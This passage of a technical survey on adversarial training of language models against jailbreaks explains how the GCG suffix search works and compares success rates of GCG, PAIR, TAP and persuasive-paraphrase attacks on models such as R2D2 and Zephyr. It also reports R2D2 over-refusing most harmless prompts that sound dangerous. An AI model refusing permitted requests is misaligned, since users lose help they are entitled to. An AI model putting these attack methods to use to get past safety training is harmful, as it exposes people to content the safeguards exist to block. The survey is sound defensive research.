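PAP-AT still complied with 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 98.8%, and its MMLU score did not fall. This looks like a small loss for the robustness gained, but the WildJailbreak result is a reason for caution. PAP-AT's harmless training data was ordinary conversation, with no persuasively worded harmless requests, and XSTest contains none either. The model may be refusing many such requests, and XSTest would not detect it.

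### Results on newer models

*MIXAT* repeats the experiment on five other models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The table gives percentages before and after PAP-AT.

| Model | Paraphrase success | GCG success | Best-of-all success | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5 → 2.5 | 85 → 55 | 100 → 77.5 | 98.8 → 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 → 10 | 80 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 85.2 |
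| Llama3-8B | 45 → 2.5 | 47.5 → 52.5 | 90 → 70 | 98.0 → 84.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.5 → 5 | 57.5 → 55 | 100 → 67.5 | 94.4 → 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 → 10 | 70 → 67.5 | 100 → 85 | 99.2 → 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60 → 35 | 70 → 80 | 100 → 100 | 98.8 → 92.0 |

The attack family used in training became less successful on every model, but GCG's success rate fell clearly only on Zephyr and Mistral. Before training, those two complied with at least 80% of plain harmful requests, while the other models complied with 30% or less. PAP-AT cut this rate to 17.5% on Zephyr and 12.5% on Mistral. GCG may therefore have become less successful because these two models learned to refuse harmful requests in general, which the Llama and Qwen models had already learned to do. On those models, training on paraphrases seems to have added almost no resistance to suffixes.

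The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did worst. Even the paraphrases still worked on 35% of requests after training, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. The paper's main method, which adds continuous perturbations to the paraphrases, cut the best-of-all rate on the same model to 7.5%, so the model could have learned more than it did from PAP-AT.

*DARWIN* (2026) compares static and changing attack sets more directly, though it trains a guard model, a separate classifier that detects unsafe content, instead of a chat model. One guard evolved together with its attacker. The static guard trained on attacks from the final, strongest attacker, with the same budget and number of samples. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the static guard caught 89.6% of unsafe content and the evolving one 95.0%, so the static guard missed about twice as much. The gap was larger on attack families kept out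 of training, which succeeded 26% of the time against the evolving guard and 49% against one trained on a fixed pool of 50 strategies. The evolving guard's pool had grown to 200 strategies, so greater variety may account for part of that difference.

Static training is most useful against attacks that people copy or lightly reword, and for teaching a model with little safety training to refuse. It is also cheap. *MIXAT* estimates that training Zephyr this way costs about $9, including less than $1 for the paraphrases. Adding suffixes to the training set costs far more, because GCG has to find them first.

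## How does automatic suffix search work, and why is it slow?

Training on paraphrases did little to stop GCG on the Llama and Qwen models, so a developer who wants protection against suffixes probably has to train on suffixes. A program has to find each suffix by trial and error, which takes about 250,000 runs of the model with standard settings.

### What the search tries to minimize

GCG comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It looks for a suffix $s$ that gives a low value of the loss

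$$L(s) = -\log P_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x,s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_{\theta}(\hat{y}_j\mid x,s,\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request and $\hat{y}$ is the target string, with length $m$ and $j$-th token $\hat{y}_j$. The loss falls as the target string becomes more probable. Minimizing this loss is the inner search of the min-max problem, with $N(x)$ limited to prompts made of the request followed by a fixed number of extra tokens, usually 20.

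The target string is the compliant opening of an answer. Zou and colleagues use target strings that repeat the request in affirmative form. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to others than to the one the attacker wrote. They also found it risky to target only the first word, because a suffix could make the model output "Sure" by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

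A fixed target also makes each prompt faster to test. Without one, the attacker would have to generate the model's answer one token at a time and then judge whether it is harmful. With a fixed target, one forward pass (a single run of the model on the whole text) gives the probability of every target token.

### One step of the search

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token per step. It first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The gradient gives an estimate of how the loss would change if any one suffix token were swapped for any other token in the vocabulary. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps.

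GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and draws 512 of them at random. It then runs the model on all 512 altered prompts, measures the actual loss of each, and starts the next step from the one with the lowest loss. Measuring all 640,000 swaps would find the best one, but each step would take 1,250 times as many forward passes.

Small changes to this procedure can affect its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works in nearly the same way as GCG but picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods, with the same number of evaluations, on making a model output 100 specific harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama 2-chat 7B, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

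### Counting the work

The standard settings are 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, so optimizing one suffix takes 256,000 candidate evaluations, the same count given in *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). The gradient computation adds one forward pass per step, for a total of 256,500. Jain and colleagues report a budget of 513,000 evaluations across two models for the original attack, exactly twice that total.

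Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If that timing is for the standard settings, the GPU runs more than 200 evaluations per second, so the search is slow only because it needs so many of them.

Adversarial training multiplies this computation by the number of attacks. For example, with the 500 weight updates and eight attack prompts that Mazeika and colleagues used in their training, running a new search for each prompt before every update would take 4,000 searches.

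| | Forward passes for the search | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| One search step | 513 | 2.4 seconds |
| One suffix (500 steps) | 256,500 | 20 minutes |
| One weight update (8 suffixes) | 2,052,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Full training run (500 updates) | about 1.03 billion | about 1,333 hours |

The full run would take almost seven days on a machine with eight A100s. R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, reuses suffixes from one update to the next and takes 16 hours on the same hardware, or 128 GPU-hours.

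The weight updates add very little computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives a formula for the number of forward passes in this kind of training. Each update takes two per attack prompt, one for the "away" term and one for the "toward" term, plus one per ordinary prompt in the batch. Eight attack prompts therefore need 16 passes for the update and about two million for the search. The search also takes most of the computation in versions of the training that need less of it. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which trains models of 1.3 to 7.5 billion parameters with a shared pool of attacks, the weight updates account for less than 3% of the total computation.

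These figures are for small models. The same paper uses a standard formula in which computation is proportional to the number of parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly ten times as much computation, or over 13,000 A100-hours, for the same 500 updates. This assumes the search needs no more steps on the larger model.

A trainer could try to save work by finding one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 harmful requests, adding a new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The suffix they found for Llama 2-chat 7B also worked on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used. But the search must then evaluate every candidate on each active request, so a step can take up to 25 times as much computation. This may explain why Jain and colleagues put the time for one attack string at hours on several GPUs rather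 than 20 minutes. A shared suffix also gives the model only one string to learn from, and the model could learn to refuse that string without becoming more resistant to others.

### Why gradients are a poor guide to token swaps

If the gradient reliably identified the best swap, GCG could test a handful of candidates per step and not 512. It is unreliable because it describes the loss only close to the current token, and every other token is some distance away. Writing $e_t$ for the embedding of the current token at position $t$, $e_i$ for the embedding of a replacement, and $g_t$ for the gradient at that position, the change in the loss is

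$$L(s^{t\to i}) - L(s) = g_t^{\top}(e_i - e_t) + \text{error}$$

GCG ranks tokens by the first term alone. The error tends to grow with the distance between the two embeddings.

The ranking can also favor the swaps with the least reliable estimates. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the first term combines how well a swap lines up with the direction that lowers the loss and how far it moves the embedding. Suppose one token lies at a distance of 1 in exactly the right direction, and another lies at a distance of 4 with an alignment of only 0.3. For a gradient of length 1, the first swap scores 1 and the second scores 1.2. GCG ranks the second higher, although most of its movement is in other directions and its estimate has to hold over four times the distance.

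Li and colleagues measured how well the gradient's ranking matched the true ranking. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. It rose to 0.285 when they penalized distant tokens, which supports the explanation above. They measured only tokens already on the shortlist, so the result doesn't show how well the gradient separates the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

*ADAPT* (2026) found similar evidence in a related problem, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The swaps that improved the result under GCG were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking. The gradient also favored certain common tokens and undervalued others that would have helped.

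In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gradient helps at all. They ran GCG on 50 prompt-injection examples, once with the gradient's shortlist of swaps and once with randomly chosen swaps. Both versions used 512 candidates, 500 steps and the same starting suffixes, and both measured the actual loss of every candidate. The average difference between their best losses was close to zero. This may not hold for jailbreaks, because the target in these tests was a single word rather than a compliant answer to a harmful request. Li and colleagues consider the gradient a meaningful but imperfect signal, and their improved search depends on it.

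GCG works despite the gradient's errors because it measures the candidates' exact losses before choosing one. For the same reason, it can tolerate the approximate prediction that *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses in place of the gradient. Methods that depend more heavily on gradients do much worse. GBDA and PEZ optimize continuous stand-ins for the tokens and convert the result into text, and neither made Vicuna-7B produce any of the 100 harmful strings in Zou and colleagues' test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attributes the brittleness of gradient-based attacks on text to this conversion. Nearly all of GCG's computation goes into measuring the candidates' exact losses.

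### The same search on embeddings

Continuous perturbations take much less computation because the perturbed embeddings don't have to match real tokens. The attack can change all the prompt's embeddings at once, by amounts small enough for the gradient to be accurate, without comparing candidates. Jain and colleagues note that even strong adversarial training on continuous data uses fewer than ten gradient steps per weight update. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while one GCG suffix takes 256,500 forward and 500 backward passes, more than 12,000 times as many in total. Jain and colleagues' figure comes mostly from work on images, but projected gradient descent has the same structure on embeddings.

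### Why one search is not enough

GCG optimizes a suffix against specific model weights. Once a weight update makes the target string improbable after that suffix, the suffix no longer reveals a weakness in the model. Other suffixes may still work, but finding them requires another search, with gradients and losses computed on the new weights.

Zou and colleagues' transfer tests show that a suffix can become closely fitted to particular models. They optimized a suffix against several Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on others during the run. Its success on the other models rose as the loss fell during the first half of the run, then declined as the loss continued to fall slowly. Paraphrase training had a similar effect in the *MIXAT* tests, where old suffixes worked on Zephyr less than half as often as newly searched ones.

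A single training update changes the weights far less than that, so an old suffix may be a good starting point for the next search even when it no longer works. Starting each search from scratch, as the 1,333-hour estimate assumes, is therefore wasteful. Some searching still has to continue during training, because otherwise the model trains on a fixed set of suffixes.

### When a weak search makes a model look robust

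Because the search is slow, developers may be tempted to cut it short, which can hide the weaknesses they want to fix. If the search fails, it returns a prompt that the model already refuses. The "away" and "toward" terms are already small for that prompt, so the update barely changes the weights, and any suffix that would have worked still works. The training log looks the same as it would for a robust model. If developers later evaluate the model with the same weak search, the attack success rate will also be low.

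Carlini and colleagues separated the two explanations by testing attacks on problems known to have a solution. They used GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and took short passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they tried up to a million token sequences in front of it and recorded which token the model produced next. They chose an output with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found one, so any failure had to come from the attack.

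Of the two attacks, ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks failed in most cases even though the model had no refusals to overcome, so they could not show much about a model that refuses.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, where gradient steps work well. Every attack made the model produce toxic text, including on MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. Text attacks had almost always failed on Vicuna itself. These results showed that Vicuna's safety training had not removed the behaviour, but images may be easier to exploit than text, so the 100% rate doesn't predict how often a perfect text attack would succeed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also work. GCG appeared later that year and got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 harmful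 requests.

GCG can fail where a stronger attack succeeds. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads, and GCG had almost never succeeded against it. Pandya and colleagues first searched for tokens that increased the model's attention to the attacker's text, then continued the search with the usual loss. Their attack succeeded in 75% of cases against a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against one of Llama 3. They allowed up to 25 tokens, while SecAlign's developers had allowed 20, which explains some of the difference. In one test on 40 examples, the larger limit raised GCG's own success rate from 12.5% to 32.5%.

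GCG's results also vary from run to run, unlike those of Mądry and colleagues' restarts on images. In Pandya and colleagues' experiments, the results depended strongly on the random starting suffix, and differences that looked large in a single run disappeared when averaged over several. Running GCG once per request can therefore miss suffixes that another run would have found, and each additional run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes.

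## How does R2D2 fit suffix search into training?

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), stores a set of attack prompts throughout training and improves a few of them slightly before each weight update. When an update makes a suffix fail, the next search starts from that suffix instead of from scratch. Reusing suffixes avoids most of the 1,333 A100-hours that a complete GCG search before every update would take.

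### The training loop

The trainer begins with a pool of 180 attack prompts, which Mazeika and colleagues call test cases. Each is a harmful request with a suffix, stored alongside its own target string. The trainer then repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each one, using the model's current weights, and put the improved version back in the pool.
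3. Compute an away loss and a toward loss on the 8 improved prompts.
4. Compute an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a batch of harmless chats.
5. Add the losses together and update the weights once.
6. After every 50th update, pick 20% of the pool at random and start those test cases over.

The first two steps are the inner search of the min-max problem, and the next three are the outer update. Mazeika and colleagues added the resets to make the suffixes more diverse. GCG changes one token per step, so five steps can alter at most five tokens of a suffix. Without resets, the pool would probably stay close to the suffixes found in the first searches, and the model could learn to resist only similar ones.

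Training starts from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has had no chat training, so the harmless chats from the UltraChat dataset have to teach the model to hold a conversation as well as keep it from refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues built on the code used to train Zephyr 7B from the same base model, which makes Zephyr the natural comparison for their model.

The idea of a persistent pool comes from research on fast adversarial training for images, and the R2D2 paper credits *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) by Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues. That method trains on the same batch of images several times in a row. It starts each pass from the pixel changes made in the previous one, and it computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass. R2D2 borrows only the reuse of earlier changes. Sharing the backward pass would hardly help with text,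 because a GCG step takes 513 forward passes and only one backward pass.

The image method reuses the same pixel changes at the very next update, when the weights have barely moved. R2D2 draws 8 test cases per update from a pool of 180, so it returns to a given one about once every 22 updates, and the weights have more time to change in between. On the other hand, pixel changes must stay small, while a suffix can turn into any string of the same length.

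### The three losses

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers an attack prompt with its target string, and $q$ the probability that it answers with a refusal. R2D2 uses the same fixed refusal for every prompt. Its losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log(1-p) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log q \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_{\theta}(a_j\mid u,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

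where $u$ is an ordinary prompt, $a$ is a good answer to it and $k$ is the answer's length in tokens. The last of these is the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, and it serves as the retain loss. The algorithm as published adds the three with equal weight. However, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* gives the away and toward losses half the weight of the chat loss and attributes those weights to R2D2.

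In the earlier example, the request is for an email that impersonates a bank, and the target string is "Sure, here is the email". Suppose that after five GCG steps the model gives the target string a probability of 60% and the refusal 5%, and that its loss on ordinary chats is 1. After some updates, the probability of the target string has fallen to 1% and that of the refusal has risen to 90%. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

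| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Away loss | 0.916 | 0.010 |
| Toward loss | 2.996 | 0.105 |
| Chat loss | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum, equal weights | 4.912 | 1.115 |
| Sum, away and toward at half weight | 2.956 | 1.058 |

Before training, the toward loss is more than three times the away loss, because the refusal is very unlikely while the target string is only fairly likely. After training, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the chats, so further training on this prompt would reduce the loss very little.

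### What happens as the target becomes unlikely

How hard a loss pushes on the weights depends on its gradient. The simplest way to compare losses is to measure the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the target string, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can rise or fall without limit:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[\log p\big] = 1-p$$

The expression on the left is R2D2's away loss. The one on the right is the simpler choice of minimizing $\log p$ itself, as in the "away" term of the general objective at the start of this report and of several later methods.

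| Probability of target string | $-\log(1-p)$ | Its gradient | $\log p$ | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.303 | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.210 | 0.9999 |

R2D2's away loss, which can't fall below zero, pushes hardest when the model is about to comply and stops pushing once the target string is unlikely. The toward loss behaves similarly, since its gradient with respect to the refusal's log-odds is $-(1-q)$, which is large in magnitude while a refusal is unlikely and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain.

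Minimizing $\log p$ does the opposite, pushing weakly when the model is sure to comply and at close to full strength when the target string is already very unlikely. Cutting the probability from 0.01% to 0.0001% makes no practical difference to a user, but it lowers $\log p$ by another 4.6. If the two losses have equal weights, that change would reduce the total loss even if the chat loss rose from 1 to 3.

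Methods that minimize $\log p$ therefore need a limit. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* sets a cutoff $c$ and flattens the loss beyond it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' \ge c\\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' < c\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss before the cutoff. Below $c$, the gradient shrinks to a thousandth. (The formula in the paper's main text has the inequality reversed, but its appendix describes clamping low values, and only that version would limit the away loss.) The usual cutoff for the away loss was −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. For Llama 2 it was −7.5, or about 0.06%. The toward loss had a cutoff of 0.5, so training mostly did little to make a refusal more likely once its probability passed 61%. In preliminary experiments, the away loss tended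 to dominate training, and when it did, the models generally stopped answering harmless requests.

R2D2's version needs no cutoff, but when the same researchers tried it with continuous perturbations, they got a considerably worse trade-off and could not find a model that was both robust and somewhat useful. They do not explain this result, which may not carry over to training on GCG suffixes because continuous attacks can change every part of a prompt at once.

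R2D2's formula also has a weakness when $p$ is the probability of the whole target string, as Mazeika and colleagues define it. That probability is a product over tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the target has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80% after the ones before it, the whole string has a probability of only 10.7%, and the away loss is 0.11. The attack still succeeds if the model always picks its most likely next token, because it then writes the entire string. In this case, most of the training signal has to come from the toward loss, which is at least 1.61 because the refusal begins with a different word, whose probability is at most 20%. Applying the away loss to each token separately would avoid the problem, since every token in the example would then contribute 1.61.

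Mazeika and colleagues contrast R2D2's aim with that of adversarial training for images, which makes a classifier's output more stable under small changes to the input. R2D2 restricts what the model can output, which is why its losses train the model to avoid one string and produce another.

### What the reported settings add up to

If the settings are read literally, 500 updates with 8 test cases each and 5 GCG steps per case make 20,000 steps, or about 111 for each of the 180 places in the pool. A full search before every update would take 500 steps per case instead of 5, so the pool cuts the search computation by a factor of 100.

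But the literal reading doesn't match the reported training time. At GCG's usual 2.4 seconds per step, 20,000 steps would take about 13 hours on one A100. Mazeika and colleagues report 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, almost ten times as much.

An unusually fast GCG timing does not explain the gap. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step of a modified GCG takes about 2.6 seconds on an H100, 2.2 times as long as a standard step. A standard step therefore takes about 1.2 seconds there, which is consistent with 2.4 seconds on an A100, an older and slower GPU. The weight updates don't explain the gap either, since they need only a tiny fraction of the passes that the search does.

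The most likely explanation is that each of the eight GPUs draws its own 8 test cases, for 64 per update, but Mazeika and colleagues do not specify whether the 8 is a total or a count per GPU. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* gives a third set of numbers. It cites the released code's documentation for a batch of 32 attack prompts and 224 ordinary chats, and it counts 2,000 updates instead of 500. The table gives the calculations for all three, assuming one shared pool of 180 and the same resets in each.

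| | 8 cases in total | 8 cases per GPU | 32 cases, 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per update | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| GCG steps in the whole run | 20,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| Steps per place in the pool | 111 | 889 | 1,778 |
| Search time at 2.4 seconds per step | 13 GPU-hours | 107 GPU-hours | 213 GPU-hours |

Only the middle column comes close to 128 GPU-hours, leaving about 21 for the weight updates and for time that GPUs spend waiting on one another. The match in running time is only indirect evidence, though. Each GPU could also keep a separate pool. There would then be 1,440 places instead of 180, each still getting 111 steps.

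Training with the settings in the right-hand column would fit into 128 GPU-hours only if the search ran much faster than usual. The same paper reports a measured time of 1,568 seconds for a single R2D2 update on one A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what Mazeika and colleagues report, and even 500 would take 218. The larger settings may describe a different run from the published one.

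The choice of settings also affects how much more computation R2D2 appears to need than later methods. The CAPO paper's main comparison is that R2D2 takes 299 times as many forward and backward passes as CAPO, which trains on continuous perturbations. That figure is based on 32 cases and 2,000 updates. The same formula gives a ratio of about 19 with 8 cases and 500 updates, and about 150 with 64 cases. Continuous training needs much less computation in every case, but the size of the saving is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

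Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle these details first. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the release of the training code and model to 26 February 2024. It also lists a later copy of the code that FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, made "for getting R2D2 working". The label suggests that the release needed adjusting before another group could use it, but doesn't identify the problem.

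### What the pool gives up

The pool saves computation by running far fewer than GCG's standard 500 steps on each suffix. Each place in the pool gets about 111 steps, but resets often divide these among more than one suffix. Each reset replaces 36 of the 180 suffixes. The tenth reset comes after the final update and has no effect, so the run starts 504 suffixes in all. If they share 20,000 steps, each gets about 40 on average. Only about 24 of the original 180 last until the end of training.

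The steps are also spread unevenly. With 8 draws per update, a test case comes up 2.2 times on average between resets, and about one in ten doesn't come up at all. With 64 draws per update from a shared pool, the average suffix gets about 317 steps, which is closer to the number in a standard attack but still lower.

The model also changes while a suffix is being optimized. By the time the trainer draws the same test case again, the model has had about 22 updates, some meant to make that suffix fail. These updates undo part of the earlier progress, which the next five steps have to recover before they can improve the suffix further. Forty steps spread over training therefore probably produce a weaker attack on the final model than forty consecutive steps against it would.

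This matters little early in the run. The base model has no safety training, so it will often comply even when the suffix has barely been optimized, and the away and toward losses are both large. This matters more as the model learns to refuse, because breaking the model then takes a longer search, but the trainer still allows only five steps per draw. If those steps fail to make the target string likely, the model learns little from the update.

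A low away loss during training is therefore a poor sign of robustness, as with any weak search. But when Mazeika and colleagues ran full-length attacks on the trained model, it resisted GCG better than any other model in their comparison, so training on partly optimized suffixes can protect a model against fully optimized ones.

The pool doesn't keep old suffixes. Each improved suffix replaces the previous version, and a reset discards a suffix entirely. If a later update makes the model vulnerable to an old suffix again, the vulnerability will go undetected unless the search happens to find that suffix or a similar one. Saving old versions and mixing some of them into each batch could reduce this risk. This would take little extra computation, since saved suffixes need no search, but it isn't part of the published algorithm.

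Even so, training on partly optimized suffixes can give a model robustness that training on continuous perturbations does not. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compares defences on a task called PasswordMatch, where inputs are 12 to 20 tokens long and the attacker adds a 10-token suffix. GCG succeeded 88% of the time against a model trained on perturbations of its internal activations, and 52% of the time against the paper's own method, which uses less compute. R2D2 was the strongest defence on the task. The suffix makes up a third or more of the input, which may be too large a change for small internal perturbations to imitate.

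*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* examines how R2D2 changes a 7-billion-parameter model internally, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that control whether it refuses but have little effect on its answers to safe prompts. After R2D2, the best place to control refusal had moved from the late layers to the early ones. One possible reason is that the toward loss rewards the model for refusing from the first word, whatever the suffix contains, though the finding alone doesn't establish that.

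## How robust did R2D2 make its models, and at what cost to helpfulness?

In the original HarmBench tests, R2D2's resistance to GCG carried over poorly to several attacks that write fluent text. When researchers tested the same model a year later, it was again very strong against GCG, but it refused about two-thirds of harmless requests that look dangerous. In a 2026 study, a separately trained version of R2D2 had much weaker protection, even against GCG.

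### The original results

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Their full results, which cover 400 requests, give 5.5% and 32.5%. They also ran two variants of the attack. A single suffix optimized for many requests at once worked 4.9% of the time against R2D2 and 21.2% against Llama 2. Suffixes optimized on a group of Llama 2 and Vicuna models never worked against R2D2, but worked 19.7% of the time against Llama 2. All three versions succeeded more than 60% of the time against the undefended Zephyr-7B.

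R2D2 did far worse than Llama 2 7B against attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. PAIR succeeded 48.0% of the time against R2D2 and 9.3% against Llama 2 7B. The figures were 60.8% and 9.3% for TAP, and 43.5% and 4.3% for Stochastic Few-Shot, where a model writes new prompts by imitating those that came closest to working. Mazeika and colleagues rank R2D2 third by average success rate, behind the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. However, a plain average over the 16 attacks in their full results also puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 ahead, with attacks succeeding 10.4% of the time against it and 18.9% against R2D2.

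The results also depend on the kind of request. HarmBench's 400 text requests consist of 200 standard ones, 100 for copyrighted text, and 100 contextual ones. A contextual request supplies material, such as a voter's profile, and asks for something harmful based on it. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 on standard requests but succeeded on 21% of contextual ones. When Mazeika and colleagues sent the contextual requests without any attack, the model complied with 48%.

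Attackers would therefore have done better on these requests without the suffix. R2D2 may have learned to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse, whatever the request. If so, GCG's low success rate against it partly reflects how well it recognizes suffixes, and is a less reliable measure of its willingness to help with harmful tasks.

### What MT-Bench missed

To check whether the model was still useful, Mazeika and colleagues ran MT-Bench, which tests general knowledge and conversation. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. They concluded that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

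The *MIXAT* researchers tested the released R2D2 model on a wider range of harmless prompts:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| MT-Bench, as a percentage | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| Compliance with 40 harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests | 100% | 30.0% |
| Compliance with XSTest's 250 safe prompts | 98.8% | 33.6% |

MT-Bench couldn't reveal the over-refusal because it contains ordinary questions, and the harmless questions R2D2 refuses are mostly ones that sound harmful. R2D2's retain loss uses only ordinary chats, so nothing in training penalized such refusals. The Llama 2 model trained without WildJailbreak's harmless prompts had the same problem.

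Mazeika and colleagues' choice of comparison model also made the loss of helpfulness look smaller. They compared R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct and found a gap of half a point out of 10 on MT-Bench. *MIXAT* compared it with Zephyr, the gap being more than a full point, or 11 percentage points. Random variation in scoring is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because repeated MT-Bench runs on other models in *MIXAT* varied by less than one percentage point.

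Even the unchanged MMLU score depends on how the test is run. Researchers often give a chat model multiple-choice questions without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. With the template, R2D2's MMLU score fell to 47.8%, while Zephyr's barely changed, at 55.6%. On the harder of two science exams, R2D2 scored 42.1% with the template and Zephyr scored 50.9%. Chat products always use the template, so these scores are closer to what users would experience.

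### Why two tests of one model disagree

The 2025 tests also included attacks. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, from Mazeika and colleagues (2024 columns) and *MIXAT* (2025 columns).

| Attack | Zephyr, 2024 | R2D2, 2024 | Zephyr, 2025 | R2D2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 65.8 | 14.2 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 90.0 | 7.5 |
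| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Persuasive paraphrases (PAP) | 32.9 | 24.3 | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| At least one attack | not reported | not reported | 100.0 | 77.5 |

In both tests, GCG almost never worked on R2D2. For most other attacks, the two tests gave very different figures, and neither test's figures were consistently higher.

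*MIXAT* probably reports higher rates for paraphrases and human-written jailbreaks because the two papers count successes differently. Mazeika and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each request and report the percentage of individual prompts that work. *MIXAT* tried ten and appears to count a request as broken if any version works, since every rate it reports is a multiple of 2.5%, or one request in 40. If ten paraphrases each had an independent 24.3% chance of success, at least one would work on 94% of requests. Paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 65% is a plausible result for the same model. Zephyr's rates rose in the same way, which supports this explanation.

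The lower rates for PAIR and TAP are harder to explain. *MIXAT* left out copyright requests, which rarely succeed under HarmBench's strict test for copied text. Leaving them out of the 2024 results as well widens the gap, because it raises R2D2's rates to about 61% for PAIR and 77% for TAP. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since three successes in a sample of 40 requests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, far below 61%.

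Several other differences could have contributed:

- **The judge inside the attack.** PAIR relies on a judge model to score each answer and decide when to stop. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models in such attacks with Mixtral 8x7B to save money, while the *MIXAT* researchers used GPT-4o as PAIR's judge. A change of judge affects which prompts the attack keeps. It can't simply have made PAIR weaker, though, since PAIR did much better against Zephyr in 2025 than in 2024.
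- **Randomness in the attack.** The *MIXAT* researchers ran PAIR three times against one model trained on continuous perturbations, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. They found that models with middling robustness vary most from run to run, so R2D2's 7.5% might have been quite different on another run.
- **Lower numerical precision.** By default, the *MIXAT* researchers stored model weights in 4 bits to save memory. On a model trained at full precision with continuous perturbations, doing so at test time reduced PAIR's success from 75% to 65%, and GCG's from 25% to 12.5%.

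Other results in *MIXAT* suggest that PAIR and TAP were weak against R2D2 in those runs. TAP prompts written against the undefended Zephyr model worked on R2D2 for 25% of requests, compared with 15% for TAP run directly against R2D2. PAIR prompts written against a model with continuous training worked on R2D2 for 20% of requests, compared with 7.5% for PAIR run directly. An attack that can adapt to its target should do at least as well as prompts transferred from another model, so the direct searches probably missed prompts that would have worked.

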